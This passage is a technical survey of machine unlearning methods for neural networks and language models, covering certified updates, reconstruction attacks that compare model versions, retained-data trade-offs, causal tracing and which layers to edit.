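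Guo and colleagues handle features learned from private data by training them with differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training that no single example can change the result much. The total ε and δ are the sums of those for the features and the last layer. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1, this reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% when the whole network was differentially private. The Newton step removes nothing from the features, and their certificate holds because they contained little about any one example from the start.

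### Certificates without convexity

Koloskova and colleagues drop the assumptions about the loss, but their updates are not closed-form. Their main method first shrinks the weights if their norm exceeds a set limit. It then fine-tunes the model on the retained data, capping the norm of each gradient and adding Gaussian noise at every step.

The proof compares two runs of this procedure on the same retained data, one starting from the original model and the other from a model that never saw the forget set. The caps limit how far apart the two runs can be, and the noise makes them progressively harder to tell apart. The procedure stops adding noise once the difference is within the chosen ε and δ.

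On CIFAR-10, with a network of about 20,000 weights, the noisy phase reduced accuracy almost to zero, and ordinary fine-tuning then restored it. With ε = 1, the model reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data and 50% after 23, compared with 18 and 30 passes for retraining from scratch. When Koloskova and colleagues applied the method to the last layers of a larger network with public features, the network reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes, while retraining took 34.

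These certificates are genuine, but the savings are modest and the method will be hard to scale. If every weight receives the same amount of noise, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. It would be nearly 600 times as long for a model with seven billion weights as for one with 20,000. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that very large models will be more difficult.

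### What the old model gives away

Even exact deletion can expose the record it removes. In the example with three points, suppose someone sees θ fall from 2 to 1 and knows that every x is 1. The original three y values must have added up to 6 and the remaining two to 2, so the deleted value was 4.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general attack in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*. Let β⁺ and β⁻ be the weights of a ridge regression before and after the deletion of a record with features x and target y. Let X hold the features of all the original records, t their targets, and C = XᵀX + λI. The two solutions satisfy

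Cβ⁺ = Xᵀt

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = Xᵀt − yx

Subtracting the second from the first gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻)x

Multiplying the change in the weights by C therefore gives the deleted record, scaled by the retrained model's error on that record. The attack recovers nothing only if that error is zero.

The attacker can estimate C well from similar public records, without the training data. Most regressions include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, which lets the attacker find the right scale for x. Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly on income data from a US census survey. They had fully retrained the models, so the result does not depend on any flaw in the unlearning. A leading membership attack on a single linear model did little better than guessing, which suggests the deletion itself created most of the risk.

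For other losses, the attacker reverses the Newton update. The developer gets the change in the weights by multiplying the deleted example's gradient by H⁻¹, so the attacker can approximately recover the gradient by multiplying that change by an estimate of H. In a linear model, this gradient is a multiple of the example's features. The reconstructions were less exact for logistic regression, but many still closely resembled the deleted records.

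The noise in Guo and colleagues' method does not protect against an attacker who compares the old and new weights. Both models share the same random perturbation b, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one set of weights from the other, leaving exactly H⁻¹g_f. The paper's guarantee that an adversary "cannot extract information" about removed data holds for someone who sees only the updated model.

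Exact unlearning can similarly make deleted text easier to extract from language models. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that uses the models from before and after exact unlearning together. On the MUSE benchmark, for one of the two language models tested, the old model alone already leaked some of the deleted text, with an extraction score of 0.114. Using both models raised the score to 0.249.

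Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, so that comparing the models released before and after a deletion reveals little. It must be applied before the first release, and it usually reduces accuracy. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Without differential privacy, removing a record from the next release therefore protects it only from people who never obtained the old one.

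## What the retained data must contain

Every update described so far needs information about what the model should keep. Least-squares updates use a sample of retained keys, AlphaEdit uses the directions orthogonal to those keys, and Newton steps use the Hessian of the loss on the retained data. This information also limits what an update can remove, because a matrix cannot change its output for one key while keeping its output for a nearly identical one.

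### When a retained key resembles the forget key

In the earlier least-squares example, the forget key was (1, 0) and the retained key was (0, 1). The update achieved 91% of the requested change and left the retained output alone. Keep both weights at 1 and the ridge penalty at 0.1, but replace the retained key with (1, 1), which lies at 45 degrees to the forget key. Then

A = (2.1, 1; 1, 1.1)

P = D(1.1, −1) / 1.31

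where D is the requested change. Multiplying P by the forget key gives 1.1/1.31, or 84% of D. Multiplying it by the retained key gives (1.1 − 1)/1.31, so the retained output moves by 8% of D.

With a retained key of (1, 0.1), only six degrees from the forget key,

A = (2.1, 0.1; 0.1, 0.11)

P = D(0.11, −0.1) / 0.221

The update now moves the forget output by 0.11/0.221, or 50% of D, and damages the retained output almost as much, moving it by (0.11 − 0.01)/0.221, or 45% of D.

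Raising the weight on the retained key to 100 cuts the damage to 1%, but the forget output then moves by only 10%. Without the ridge penalty, the update is P = D(1, −10), which changes the forget output by exactly D and leaves the retained output unchanged. However, it also moves the output for the key (0, 1), which belongs to neither set, by ten times the requested change in the opposite direction.

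In a GPT-style model, the hidden state at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token. "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in" therefore produce the same key at "Curie". An edit to the MLP output there affects both sentences equally, whatever data is retained. The editor can only choose a new output that still encodes the facts about her that should be kept, which a generic neutral output does not. Collecting keys at later tokens, where the sentences differ, avoids identical keys.

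### What a sample of keys leaves out

Nobody can collect a key for everything a language model knows. Lin and colleagues represent general knowledge with a sample of 100,000 entries of encyclopedic text. Batorski and colleagues mostly use the retained data that come with each benchmark. For the hazardous biology test, however, they took retained keys from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found this essential for preserving the model's general knowledge.

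Under GROM's formula, the update does the most damage to uncollected keys that resemble the forget keys in a way that no retained key does. A sample of general text is likely to miss these keys, because they belong to facts closely related to the forgotten ones. The update does not damage keys at right angles to all the collected keys.

Removing 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2 with ZeroUnlearn-GD cut the model's accuracy on related facts by two-fifths. But its perplexity on general text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 12.88 to 13.05. Testing on general text alone would have missed most of the damage.

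The number of retained keys also matters. In the ZsRE test, Batorski and colleagues used 1,000 retained facts and edited the output head, whose inputs in the 3B model have 3,072 components. With one key per fact, the retained keys can span at most 1,000 dimensions. In the remaining 2,072 or more dimensions, only the ridge penalty limits the edit.

### Which directions count as empty

The null space that AlphaEdit and ZeroUnlearn-GD rely on is only approximate. A sample of 100,000 varied keys with a few thousand components each will normally vary at least slightly in every direction, so few if any eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ will be exactly zero. The editor has to choose a cutoff and treat every direction whose eigenvalue falls below it as part of the null space.

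Suppose the retained keys have average squared components of 100, 1 and 0.01 along three axes, and the forget key is (1, 2, 1). AlphaEdit's formula then gives:

| Cutoff | Directions open to the edit | Share of the requested change achieved | Typical change in retained outputs, as a share of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | Third | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | Second and third | 83% | 33% |

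A higher cutoff lets the edit remove more, but the retained outputs are no longer exactly preserved.

A direction with a small eigenvalue can also have a rare but important use. The average of 0.01 along the third axis could mean that 40 of the 100,000 keys have a component of 5 along that axis and the rest have none. With a cutoff of 0.1, the edit would move the outputs for those 40 keys by 2.5 times the requested change, although the typical disturbance is only 5%. If the 40 keys all came from articles about one obscure subject, the model could lose that subject while the average hardly changed.

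### How strongly to protect the retained data

Batorski and colleagues varied the retained-data weight w_r on the version of TOFU with 10% of the authors to forget, and held the other settings fixed, including a forget weight of 1. Their forget efficacy score averages three measures of how poorly the model reproduces the answers it should forget. Before any edit, forget efficacy was 0.199 and model utility was 0.601.

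| Retained-data weight | Model utility | Forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.979 |
| 25 | 0.295 | 0.965 |
| 50 | 0.508 | 0.943 |
| 100 | 0.585 | 0.906 |
| 200 | 0.605 | 0.841 |
| 400 | 0.597 | 0.756 |
| 1,600 | 0.598 | 0.367 |

With zero weight on the retained data, the edit gets the best forgetting score in the table but destroys the model's utility. Weighting the retained and forget data equally preserves utility no better. A weight of 1,600 on the retained data preserves utility, but forgetting improves only about a fifth as much as it does with zero weight.

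Batorski and colleagues chose a weight of 100, which gives the best average of the two scores. The retrained model's forget efficacy works out to about 0.81, between the results for weights of 200 and 400. To imitate retraining, they would therefore have needed a higher weight, which protects the retained data more strongly but lowers the forgetting score.

The best weight also depends on how much the retained and forgotten data overlap. Batorski and colleagues used a weight of 10 for MUSE News and 80 for MUSE Books, because the retained data for Books come from a fan wiki about the same characters as the forgotten novels. The ridge penalty mattered much less. Varying it by a factor of 100 changed the average score on TOFU by 0.005.

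### Words that both sets share

GROM's token suppression reduces this conflict through the factor α, which weakens the suppression of words that are common in the retained data. When Batorski and colleagues set α to 1 everywhere, the combined score for forgetting and utility fell from 55.5 to 42.1 on MUSE News, barely above the unedited model's 40.5. The score fell from 0.79 to 0.73 on the 5% version of TOFU, and by less on the other two benchmarks they tested.

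The same factor, α, can exempt the secret itself from unlearning. A phone number consists of digits, and if digits are as common in the retained data as in the forget set, α is zero for each digit. The same could happen with a birth month or a common diagnosis. These facts are private because they are connected to a particular person, but α depends only on how often each word occurs.

At such a position the formula sets the target change to zero, so the forget term penalises any change to the output there. The edit therefore protects the matrix's response at the point where the model is about to produce the next digit. Changes at neighbouring positions may still disrupt the answer, but the objective does not require this.

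### Replacing the data with a summary

A larger sample protects more, but an iterative method cannot run through millions of retained tokens at every step. K-FADE, the method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026), instead compresses the retained data into matrices. It looks for the weight change δ that raises the loss on the forget set most for a given change in the model's predictions on the retained data. For small δ, the change in predictions is about ½δᵀGδ, where G is a curvature matrix computed from the retained data. The best direction for δ is then G⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the forget loss.

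For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, G would have a trillion entries. K-FADE approximates it with two smaller matrices that have two million entries in total. For the down-projection, one is the second-moment matrix of the keys, which ROME and MEMIT also estimate from sample text. The other measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction of the layer's output.

K-FADE reduced a 7B model's accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%. McKinney and colleagues also compared the edited and original models on 30,000 ordinary instructions that they had not used to compute G. The two models' predictions diverged by an average of 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for the next-best method. A summary of general text can therefore preserve a model's behaviour on inputs well beyond that text. But the edited model wrote gibberish in response to some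 prompts, mostly ones that mentioned viruses, hacking or cybersecurity, where harmless knowledge is most similar to the forget set.

That test took eight steps, with G recomputed each time. On TOFU, a single step brought the model's relative preference for right and wrong answers about the forgotten authors close to the retrained model's. But it also considerably damaged the model's answers about the retained authors, even though G was computed from data about them. When the forget set was 10% of the authors, the overlap between those answers and the reference answers was 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of removal.

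### When the original data are gone

A company may have deleted its training data, or may have obtained the model from someone else. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use a surrogate dataset that resembles the original. If H_s is the average Hessian on the surrogate data and H_f the average on the m examples to be forgotten, out of n in total, they estimate the Hessian of the retained data as

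(nH_s − mH_f) / (n − m)

They take a Newton step with this estimate and then add Gaussian noise to the weights. The noise grows with the total variation distance between the surrogate and original data, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A poor surrogate therefore reduces the model's accuracy, but the certificate still holds as long as the distance is known and the loss is strongly convex.

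Without the original data, however, nobody can measure that distance, so Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the trained model, partly by generating inputs that are typical according to the model. They acknowledge that this estimate may weaken the guarantee. They also tune the constants that describe the loss, so the certificates in their experiments are approximate. The updated models still performed well. With the least similar surrogate tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 76.1% test accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the retrained one.

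In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) do not use a surrogate. They perturb the weights at random many times, measure how the loss on the forget set changes, and fit a Hessian to the results. The fit should use changes in the loss on the retained data, which they cannot compute, so they assume that the two losses change by similar amounts. Their argument that both changes are tiny when the perturbation is tiny does not show that the estimate is accurate, because the curvature term they want to estimate shrinks even faster than those changes.

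For a quadratic loss, a perturbation δ changes the forget loss by g_fᵀδ + ½δᵀH_fδ, where H_f is now the Hessian of that loss. Over many random perturbations, the linear term averages out of the fit because δ and −δ are equally likely, so the best-fitting matrix is H_f itself. Using the method therefore amounts to assuming that the forget set is a representative sample of the retained data.

Ahmed and colleagues chose their forget sets at random, which fits that assumption. On CIFAR-10, the updated classifier matched the retrained one when they deleted 5% of the data. When they deleted 15%, the updated classifier's test accuracy was 59%, compared with 73% for the retrained one. Real deletion requests are rarely random samples, and a forget set of one person's records or one topic could give a much worse estimate.

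### Facts that the retained data imply

An update can preserve every fact it should and still let someone infer the forgotten one. Suppose a model is meant to forget that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, but retains that her sister Bronisława was born there and that the sisters were born in the same city. Anyone who gets both retained facts from the model can infer Marie's birthplace. A least-squares update explicitly protects these two facts if their keys are in the retained sample.

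Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can deduce it from the remaining facts with a given set of rules. This is stricter than the retraining standard, which lets a model keep the premises. To meet the stricter standard, an editor must remove the target fact and enough premises to break every deduction of it. The editor can often choose which premises to remove. In the Curie example, removing either of the two is enough.

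Their recall score is the largest share of any such minimal set that a method removes. An edit that removed only Curie's birthplace would score one half. Wu and colleagues built a test from 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They tried four unlearning methods, none of them a closed-form update, on models up to Llama 3 8B. The methods were good at removing the target alone, but when used to remove a single fact so that it couldn't be deduced from other facts, they either left too many premises or lost more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

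Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, choose the premises by calculation. Their method, DUMIC, asks the model about the subject and also decodes related names from its intermediate layers, which reveals connections that its answers omit. A language model then checks which chains of facts support the target. Of the sets of facts that break every chain, DUMIC selects the one in which the model has the lowest total confidence.

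Suppose the goal is to make a model forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. The model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and that Molly is his mother, 80% confident that Arthur is Ginny's father, and 60% confident that Molly is her mother. To keep the model from inferring the sibling relationship through either parent, an update can remove the facts about Ginny's parents, whose confidences add up to 1.4, or those about Ron's, which add up to 1.8. Choosing the smaller total makes the model forget who Ginny's parents are, although nobody asked for that. Weighting facts by confidence also assumes that the facts a model is most confident about are the ones most worth keeping.

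Wang and colleagues tested two models of about 30 billion parameters and found that target facts could still be reliably inferred when unlearning left the supporting facts in place. DUMIC's enlarged forget set can be used with any unlearning method, including a closed-form one. But the added premises are about the same people as the retained data, so their keys are likely to overlap with retained keys more than the target's did. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark that includes chains of two and three facts, reports a similar problem with its own method, which lost accuracy on neighbouring facts closely entangled with the target.

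Chains are also only one way to recover a forgotten fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes six, including through an alias and by ruling out the alternatives. For example, if a model retains the facts that one of four siblings was born in Warsaw and that the other three were born elsewhere, the fourth sibling's birthplace can be deduced even though no chain of facts links that sibling to the city.

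## Whether the edited layer is where the information is

Least-squares and projection updates usually change the down-projections of a few MLP layers. If the model also stores the same fact elsewhere, an update can work exactly as intended at the edited layer and still leave another copy intact, even with a perfect sample of retained data.

### What one edit leaves unchanged

Adding up the residual stream over all L layers gives the final hidden state at a token position:

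h(L) = h(0) + Σ [a(l) + m(l)]

Here h(0) is the token's embedding, and the sum runs over every layer. Suppose an editor adds Δ to the down-projection of layer e. For the same prompt, the new final state is

h′(L) = h(L) + Δk + Σ [δa(l) + δm(l)]

This second sum runs only over the layers above e, and δa(l) and δm(l) are the changes in those layers' outputs caused by the altered input.

The edit doesn't change the embedding or the outputs of earlier layers. It also doesn't change the attention output of layer e, because attention comes before the MLP within a layer. Any information about Warsaw in those terms is still in the stream at the input to the edited MLP.

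Attention heads in layer e and below also read the hidden state at "Curie" before the edit can affect it, so the edit cannot stop them from copying "Warsaw" to the last token of the prompt. The weights above layer e are unchanged too, so a later MLP that also stores the fact can write it back into the residual stream if it still responds to the name.

Suppose that at the last token "Warsaw" leads every other city by 10 points, with 4 points coming from the layers below e, 3 from the MLP in layer e and 3 from the layers above. If the later layers' contributions don't change, deleting the edited MLP's contribution cuts the lead to 7, and the model still answers "Warsaw". To change the answer, the edited MLP has to contribute less than −7. This outweighs the 7 points from the other layers but doesn't remove them, and the 4 points from the layers below e can still be decoded from the residual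 stream just below layer e.

A changed answer is therefore poor evidence that the edited matrix held the fact. Researchers have tried to find where facts are stored by other means, mostly causal tracing.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is the three-run experiment that Meng and colleagues used to link facts to MLPs. It measures how far restoring a hidden vector v repairs the answer after noise has garbled the subject's name:

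effect = p(answer | noisy name, v restored) − p(answer | noisy name)

Dividing this by the total drop the noise caused gives a scale from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair). In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of", and noise reduced that probability to 0.001. If restoring a vector raised it to 0.47, the scaled effect would be about 0.51.

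In practice, researchers restore a window of adjacent layers at once, often five or ten. With a window of five, the effect reported for layer 6 comes from restoring layers 4 to 8 together.

Tracing finds vectors that are enough to restore the answer during one run of the model, but it does not directly identify which weights hold the information. An MLP's output may restore "Seattle" because the MLP's own weights link Seattle to the Space Needle, or because an earlier layer had already put that information into the MLP's input.

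### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues used average tracing results to choose the layer that ROME edits. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for an individual fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at each of nine layers. ROME and MEMIT usually edit within layers 4 to 9 of this model, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

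Editing success at layer 6 correlated at −0.13 with the tracing effect there, so facts with a strong trace at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. On average, it achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing results to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another dataset, another model and another way of locating facts.

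They also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the true answer instead of raising that of a false one. Across all their versions of the editing task and four editing procedures, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation. The link was clearest when they edited the model to give the right answer even when the name was garbled. This is what tracing itself does, but it has little practical use.

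Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, and an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. They summarise it as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This can help with correcting an outdated answer, since editing almost any layer will work, but it is a problem for removing a fact, because editing a layer that never held the fact can still change the answer.

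Later studies mostly agree that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing every fact at the same layer with choosing the best layer for each fact. For GPT-2 XL on ZsRE, the success rates were 99.9% and 100%. On WikiBio, a harder dataset, they were 82.6% and 89.0%, while the layer that tracing selected achieved only 68.9%. Datta and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge relevant to editing is spread unevenly across the layers. It could equally mean that edits at some layers are better at overriding the rest, since the success rate measures only whether the new answer appears.

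The traced location can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few examples, but if the fact were stored in one place, rephrasing the prompt should not shift the traced location by eight layers.

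*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more regular pattern for rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule traced to layers 2 to 4, and particular instances traced to layers 13 to 15. The paper's method therefore edits the two groups of layers separately. Tracing only the instances would have missed layers 2 to 4.

Tracing does predict the best layers in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, LLaDA and Dream. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream remained effective beyond the layers where tracing found the facts.

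### How ZeroUnlearn and GROM chose their layers

Lin and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts before applying ZeroUnlearn. They write in the main text that they edited the layers with the greatest causal effect in order to change the parameters most responsible for retrieving facts.

In the appendix, Lin and colleagues report that the MLP effect at the last token of the subject's name peaked in the early layers of both Llama models, which they interpret as a sign of knowledge retrieval. But editing those layers "significantly compromises the model's general capabilities", so they edited layers in the middle of the network, where the effect peaked at the last token of the prompt.

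The early layers therefore keep their original weights, and whatever they retrieve enters the residual stream before the edited layers. ZeroUnlearn's exact guarantee, M_fᵀD = 0, does not cover the early layers' outputs.

The evidence for the middle layers also comes from a different token than the one the formula uses. For "Marie Curie was born in the city of", ZeroUnlearn takes its key from "Curie", but the tracing peak that justifies the choice of layer is at "of". This may partly explain why most of the original answers on ZsRE survived an edit exactly orthogonal to the old outputs.

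Another of their experiments is weak evidence that three layers are too few. They compared ZeroUnlearn with negative preference optimization (NPO), an iterative method that trains a model to treat the answers it should forget as bad examples. On the first of RWKU's three difficulty levels, NPO lowered the forget score from 39.66 to 39.07 when restricted to the same three layers, and to 35.91 when allowed to change the whole model. On ZsRE, however, the two versions scored almost the same, at 30.77 and 30.44.

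Batorski and colleagues choose which layers GROM edits by calculating how much each MLP's output at the forget positions directly raises the score of the correct next token, rather than by tracing. They average this over the forget set, subtract the same average for the retained data, and edit the band of neighbouring layers with the highest result. This finds the layers that contribute most directly to the answer in the output, but it can miss an earlier layer that retrieves the fact in a form that later layers still have to convert into words.

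They then compared the selected band with other choices, keeping the remaining settings fixed. The scores combine forgetting and utility, and higher is better.

| MLP layers edited | TOFU 10% | TOFU 5% | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layers of the network | 0.492 | 0.494 | 45.80 | 46.48 |
| Random layers | 0.705 | 0.492 | 49.11 | 71.60 |
| Last layer of the selected band | 0.672 | 0.710 | 42.42 | 58.92 |
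| Last two layers of the selected band | 0.716 | 0.723 | 44.17 | 64.66 |
| Selected band | 0.747 | 0.790 | 55.49 | 76.27 |
| Wider band | 0.740 | 0.735 | 45.53 | 72.33 |

Editing the selected band of layers gives the best results on all four benchmarks. On the 10% version of TOFU, the band has five layers, and widening it to eight slightly lowers the score. Measured from the unedited model's score of 0.40, editing a single layer gives 78% of the selected band's improvement, and editing five random layers gives 88%. On the 5% version, editing random layers ruins the model. The fixed settings presumably suited the selected band, so the alternatives might do better with settings tuned for them.

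GROM's formula also works on the output matrix of an attention layer, because that matrix also writes directly into the residual stream. On the 5% version of TOFU, editing the attention matrices scored 0.793, and editing the MLPs scored 0.790. The two edits change different weights but score about the same, so the score does not establish that either edit changed the weights that held the facts. Editing the MLPs scored higher elsewhere, for example 0.747 against 0.706 on the 10% version.

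### A model with a known storage site

Nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores a particular fact, so all these comparisons are indirect. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew where certain facts were stored. They continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on text that included personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. Text about a group could change only that group's weights.

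Boglioni and colleagues then used several methods to unlearn the details of three groups, and examined which weights each method had changed. Their precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the storage site shows stronger signs of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight outside it. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5.

For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, had the highest score among the existing methods, at 0.515. AlphaEdit, the only closed-form editor tested, scored no higher and caused the least forgetting. A simple iterative method that was told which weights to change scored 0.915. It caused slightly more forgetting than SimNPO, and its model revealed the fewest addresses when the researchers later trained the models on other people's details.

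The test puts closed-form editors at a disadvantage. The weights that store each group are scattered over almost every matrix in the model, while AlphaEdit adds a low-rank matrix to a few whole down-projections, which changes nearly all the weights in them. AlphaEdit could therefore hardly score much above 0.5. Ordinary training may not scatter facts this way. Boglioni and colleagues also took the layers to edit from earlier work on AlphaEdit and did not trace their own models.

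SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the method that was given their location, although it changed the weights that stored them only slightly more than other weights. An update can therefore get a good forgetting score without being concentrated where the information is stored.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

When more than one layer holds a fact, an editor can change several. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, edit several layers to remove everything a model knows about an entity, such as the actor Jackie Chan. They first traced 100 well-known entities. MLPs in the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the name, and attention mattered near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt. Disabling the MLPs weakened the tracing effect much more than disabling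 attention did, so they edit the MLPs and leave the attention weights unchanged, even though disabling attention also had some effect.

CAE collects facts about the entity from the Wikidata database, turns them into prompts and adds rewordings. It keeps the keys that account for most of the variation among the prompts. For each remaining prompt, it uses numerical optimisation to find a vector to add to the hidden state at one layer, so that the model gives an answer such as "unknown". A penalty keeps the altered hidden states close to one another. Finally, CAE uses MEMIT's closed-form solution and spreads the required changes across several layers.

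The penalty reduces a conflict between prompts that begin with "Jackie Chan". These prompts share one key at "Chan", just as the two sentences about Marie Curie shared one at "Curie". If the search chose a different target for each prompt, the least-squares formula could only produce a compromise between them. A shared target avoids this and suits the task because the editor wants to remove all the facts. Han and colleagues report that their method makes models forget more accurately and robustly than earlier editing methods did, with only tens of prompts for each entity.

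Spreading an edit across several layers does not necessarily remove the fact at each of them. Suppose the hidden state has to move by r in total and four layers each contribute a quarter of that. Someone who reads the residual stream layer by layer would find the original state unchanged before the first edited layer, moved by only r/4 after it, and moved by the full r only after the fourth.

### Forming an answer and reading it out

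An editor could look for the stage where the model retrieves the fact instead of pursuing every copy. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposed targeting the MLPs that look facts up rather than the later components that extract an attribute for the output. The reasoning was that if the knowledge remains in the residual stream, an attacker may find another way to extract it.

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated the two stages experimentally in *TULIP*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1 on all of TOFU's invented authors and another, the retrained model, on all but the 5% of the data to be forgotten. They gave both models the same question and the beginning of its answer. At one layer, they then replaced the retrained model's hidden state at the last token with the other model's, and let the retrained model finish the calculation.

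The retrained model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forgotten answers on its own, presumably because many words can be guessed from the question and the words before them. It predicted 100% when given the transplanted hidden state. Its later layers had never learned these facts, so the missing information must have come from that single vector.

A transplant near the last layer is bound to work because little computation remains, so the useful measure is how early it works. For each token, Kim and colleagues identified the earliest layer from which the transplant succeeded at every later layer. The model is still forming the answer before this boundary and only reads it out afterward. The boundary varied widely between tokens, so no single layer marks the point at which the model has formed all the forgotten answers.

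Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should disrupt how the model forms an answer and leave intact how it reads that answer out, since even a model that never saw the facts can do the reading out. By this standard, an edit above the boundary between the two stages comes too late, because the hidden state entering the edited layer already determines the answer. On TOFU, GROM edits layers near the end of the network, which may well lie above the boundary for many tokens, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

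Their method, TULIP, estimates the boundary separately for each token with the logit lens, which applies the model's output head to an intermediate layer's hidden state to see which tokens it would predict there. TULIP then trains the model by gradient descent until the hidden state at the boundary is at right angles to the answer's row in the output head. Its forget quality is the p-value of a test for differences from the retrained model, so a high value means the test found little difference. On the 5% version of TOFU with Llama-3.1, TULIP scored 0.89, and the best of five other methods scored 0.54. But with a smaller Llama model and 10% of the data to forget, TULIP scored 0.16, while LUNAR, which uses one fixed layer, scored 0.37.

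These results are reasonable evidence for choosing layers token by token. But being at right angles to one token's row does not rule out information in other directions, as the example with e₃ and e₄ showed for ZeroUnlearn.

### Reading deleted facts from the stream

In 2023, Patil and colleagues tried to recover facts from models after ROME had supposedly deleted them. Their white-box attack applies the logit lens to the hidden states of intermediate layers and collects likely tokens as candidate answers. When allowed 20 candidates, the attack found the deleted answer 38% of the time, even though the edited model could assign that answer zero probability in its final output. A black-box attack that only reworded the question and sampled answers succeeded 29% of the time.

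Lucky guesses probably account for some of these successes. In the paper's illustration of the attacks, the deleted answer is "Spain", which could easily be among 20 candidates for a question about a country. Without results from the same attack on a retrained model, we can't tell from the 38% how much information the edits left.

Patil and colleagues also tested a defence that makes the edit lower the answer's score in the intermediate hidden states as well as in the final output. This cut the white-box attack's success rate from 38% to 2.4% without further damage to the model's other knowledge. The original edit therefore failed partly because its objective constrained only the output.

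The improvement is harder to interpret as removal, because the defence targets the same kind of readout that the attack uses. The defences did less well against attacks they were not designed for. Adding reworded questions to the edit stopped the rewording attack only when the edit was strong enough to damage the model.

### What the silent-output theorem assumes

The logit lens can find only information that the output head can decode. Reisizadeh and colleagues train a separate decoder instead, because the logit lens would miss the secrets their theorem describes, which are hidden along a direction d that has no effect on the output head's results.

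The theorem starts by splitting the hidden state R at one generation step into four parts:

R = r₀ + μ_S d + ζd + ξ

Here r₀ is the average hidden state, μ_S is the average position along d for the secret S, ζ is the remaining variation along d, and ξ is everything at right angles to d. Any hidden state can be split this way. The theorem assumes that ζ is Gaussian with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ are independent of both the secret and the context (the prompt and the answer so far).

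An ordinary transformer cannot satisfy these assumptions. It calculates R from the context without randomness, so the context and the secret together determine ζ, which therefore cannot be independent of them unless it is constant. The theorem applies instead to a network with random noise in its hidden state.

Its lower bound on the information in the hidden state also depends on the entropy power of μ_S, which is zero whenever the secret has a finite number of possible values. If the secret is one of eight cities, for example, the lower bound is zero bits.

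The main point holds despite both problems, because the earlier example with positions +1 and −1 along d needs only two secrets and no noise. But the theorem's formulas are unsuitable for estimating how much information a real edited model retains.

The closest equivalent among closed-form updates is GROM's edit to the output head for ZsRE. An MLP edit does not change the output head, so it can hide information this way only by moving it into directions the head already ignores.

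### Probing every layer

To find out what real unlearned models retain, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe for each layer. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's output head and learns to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained the probes on one part of the forget set and tested them on the other, so a probe couldn't score well just by memorising its training answers.

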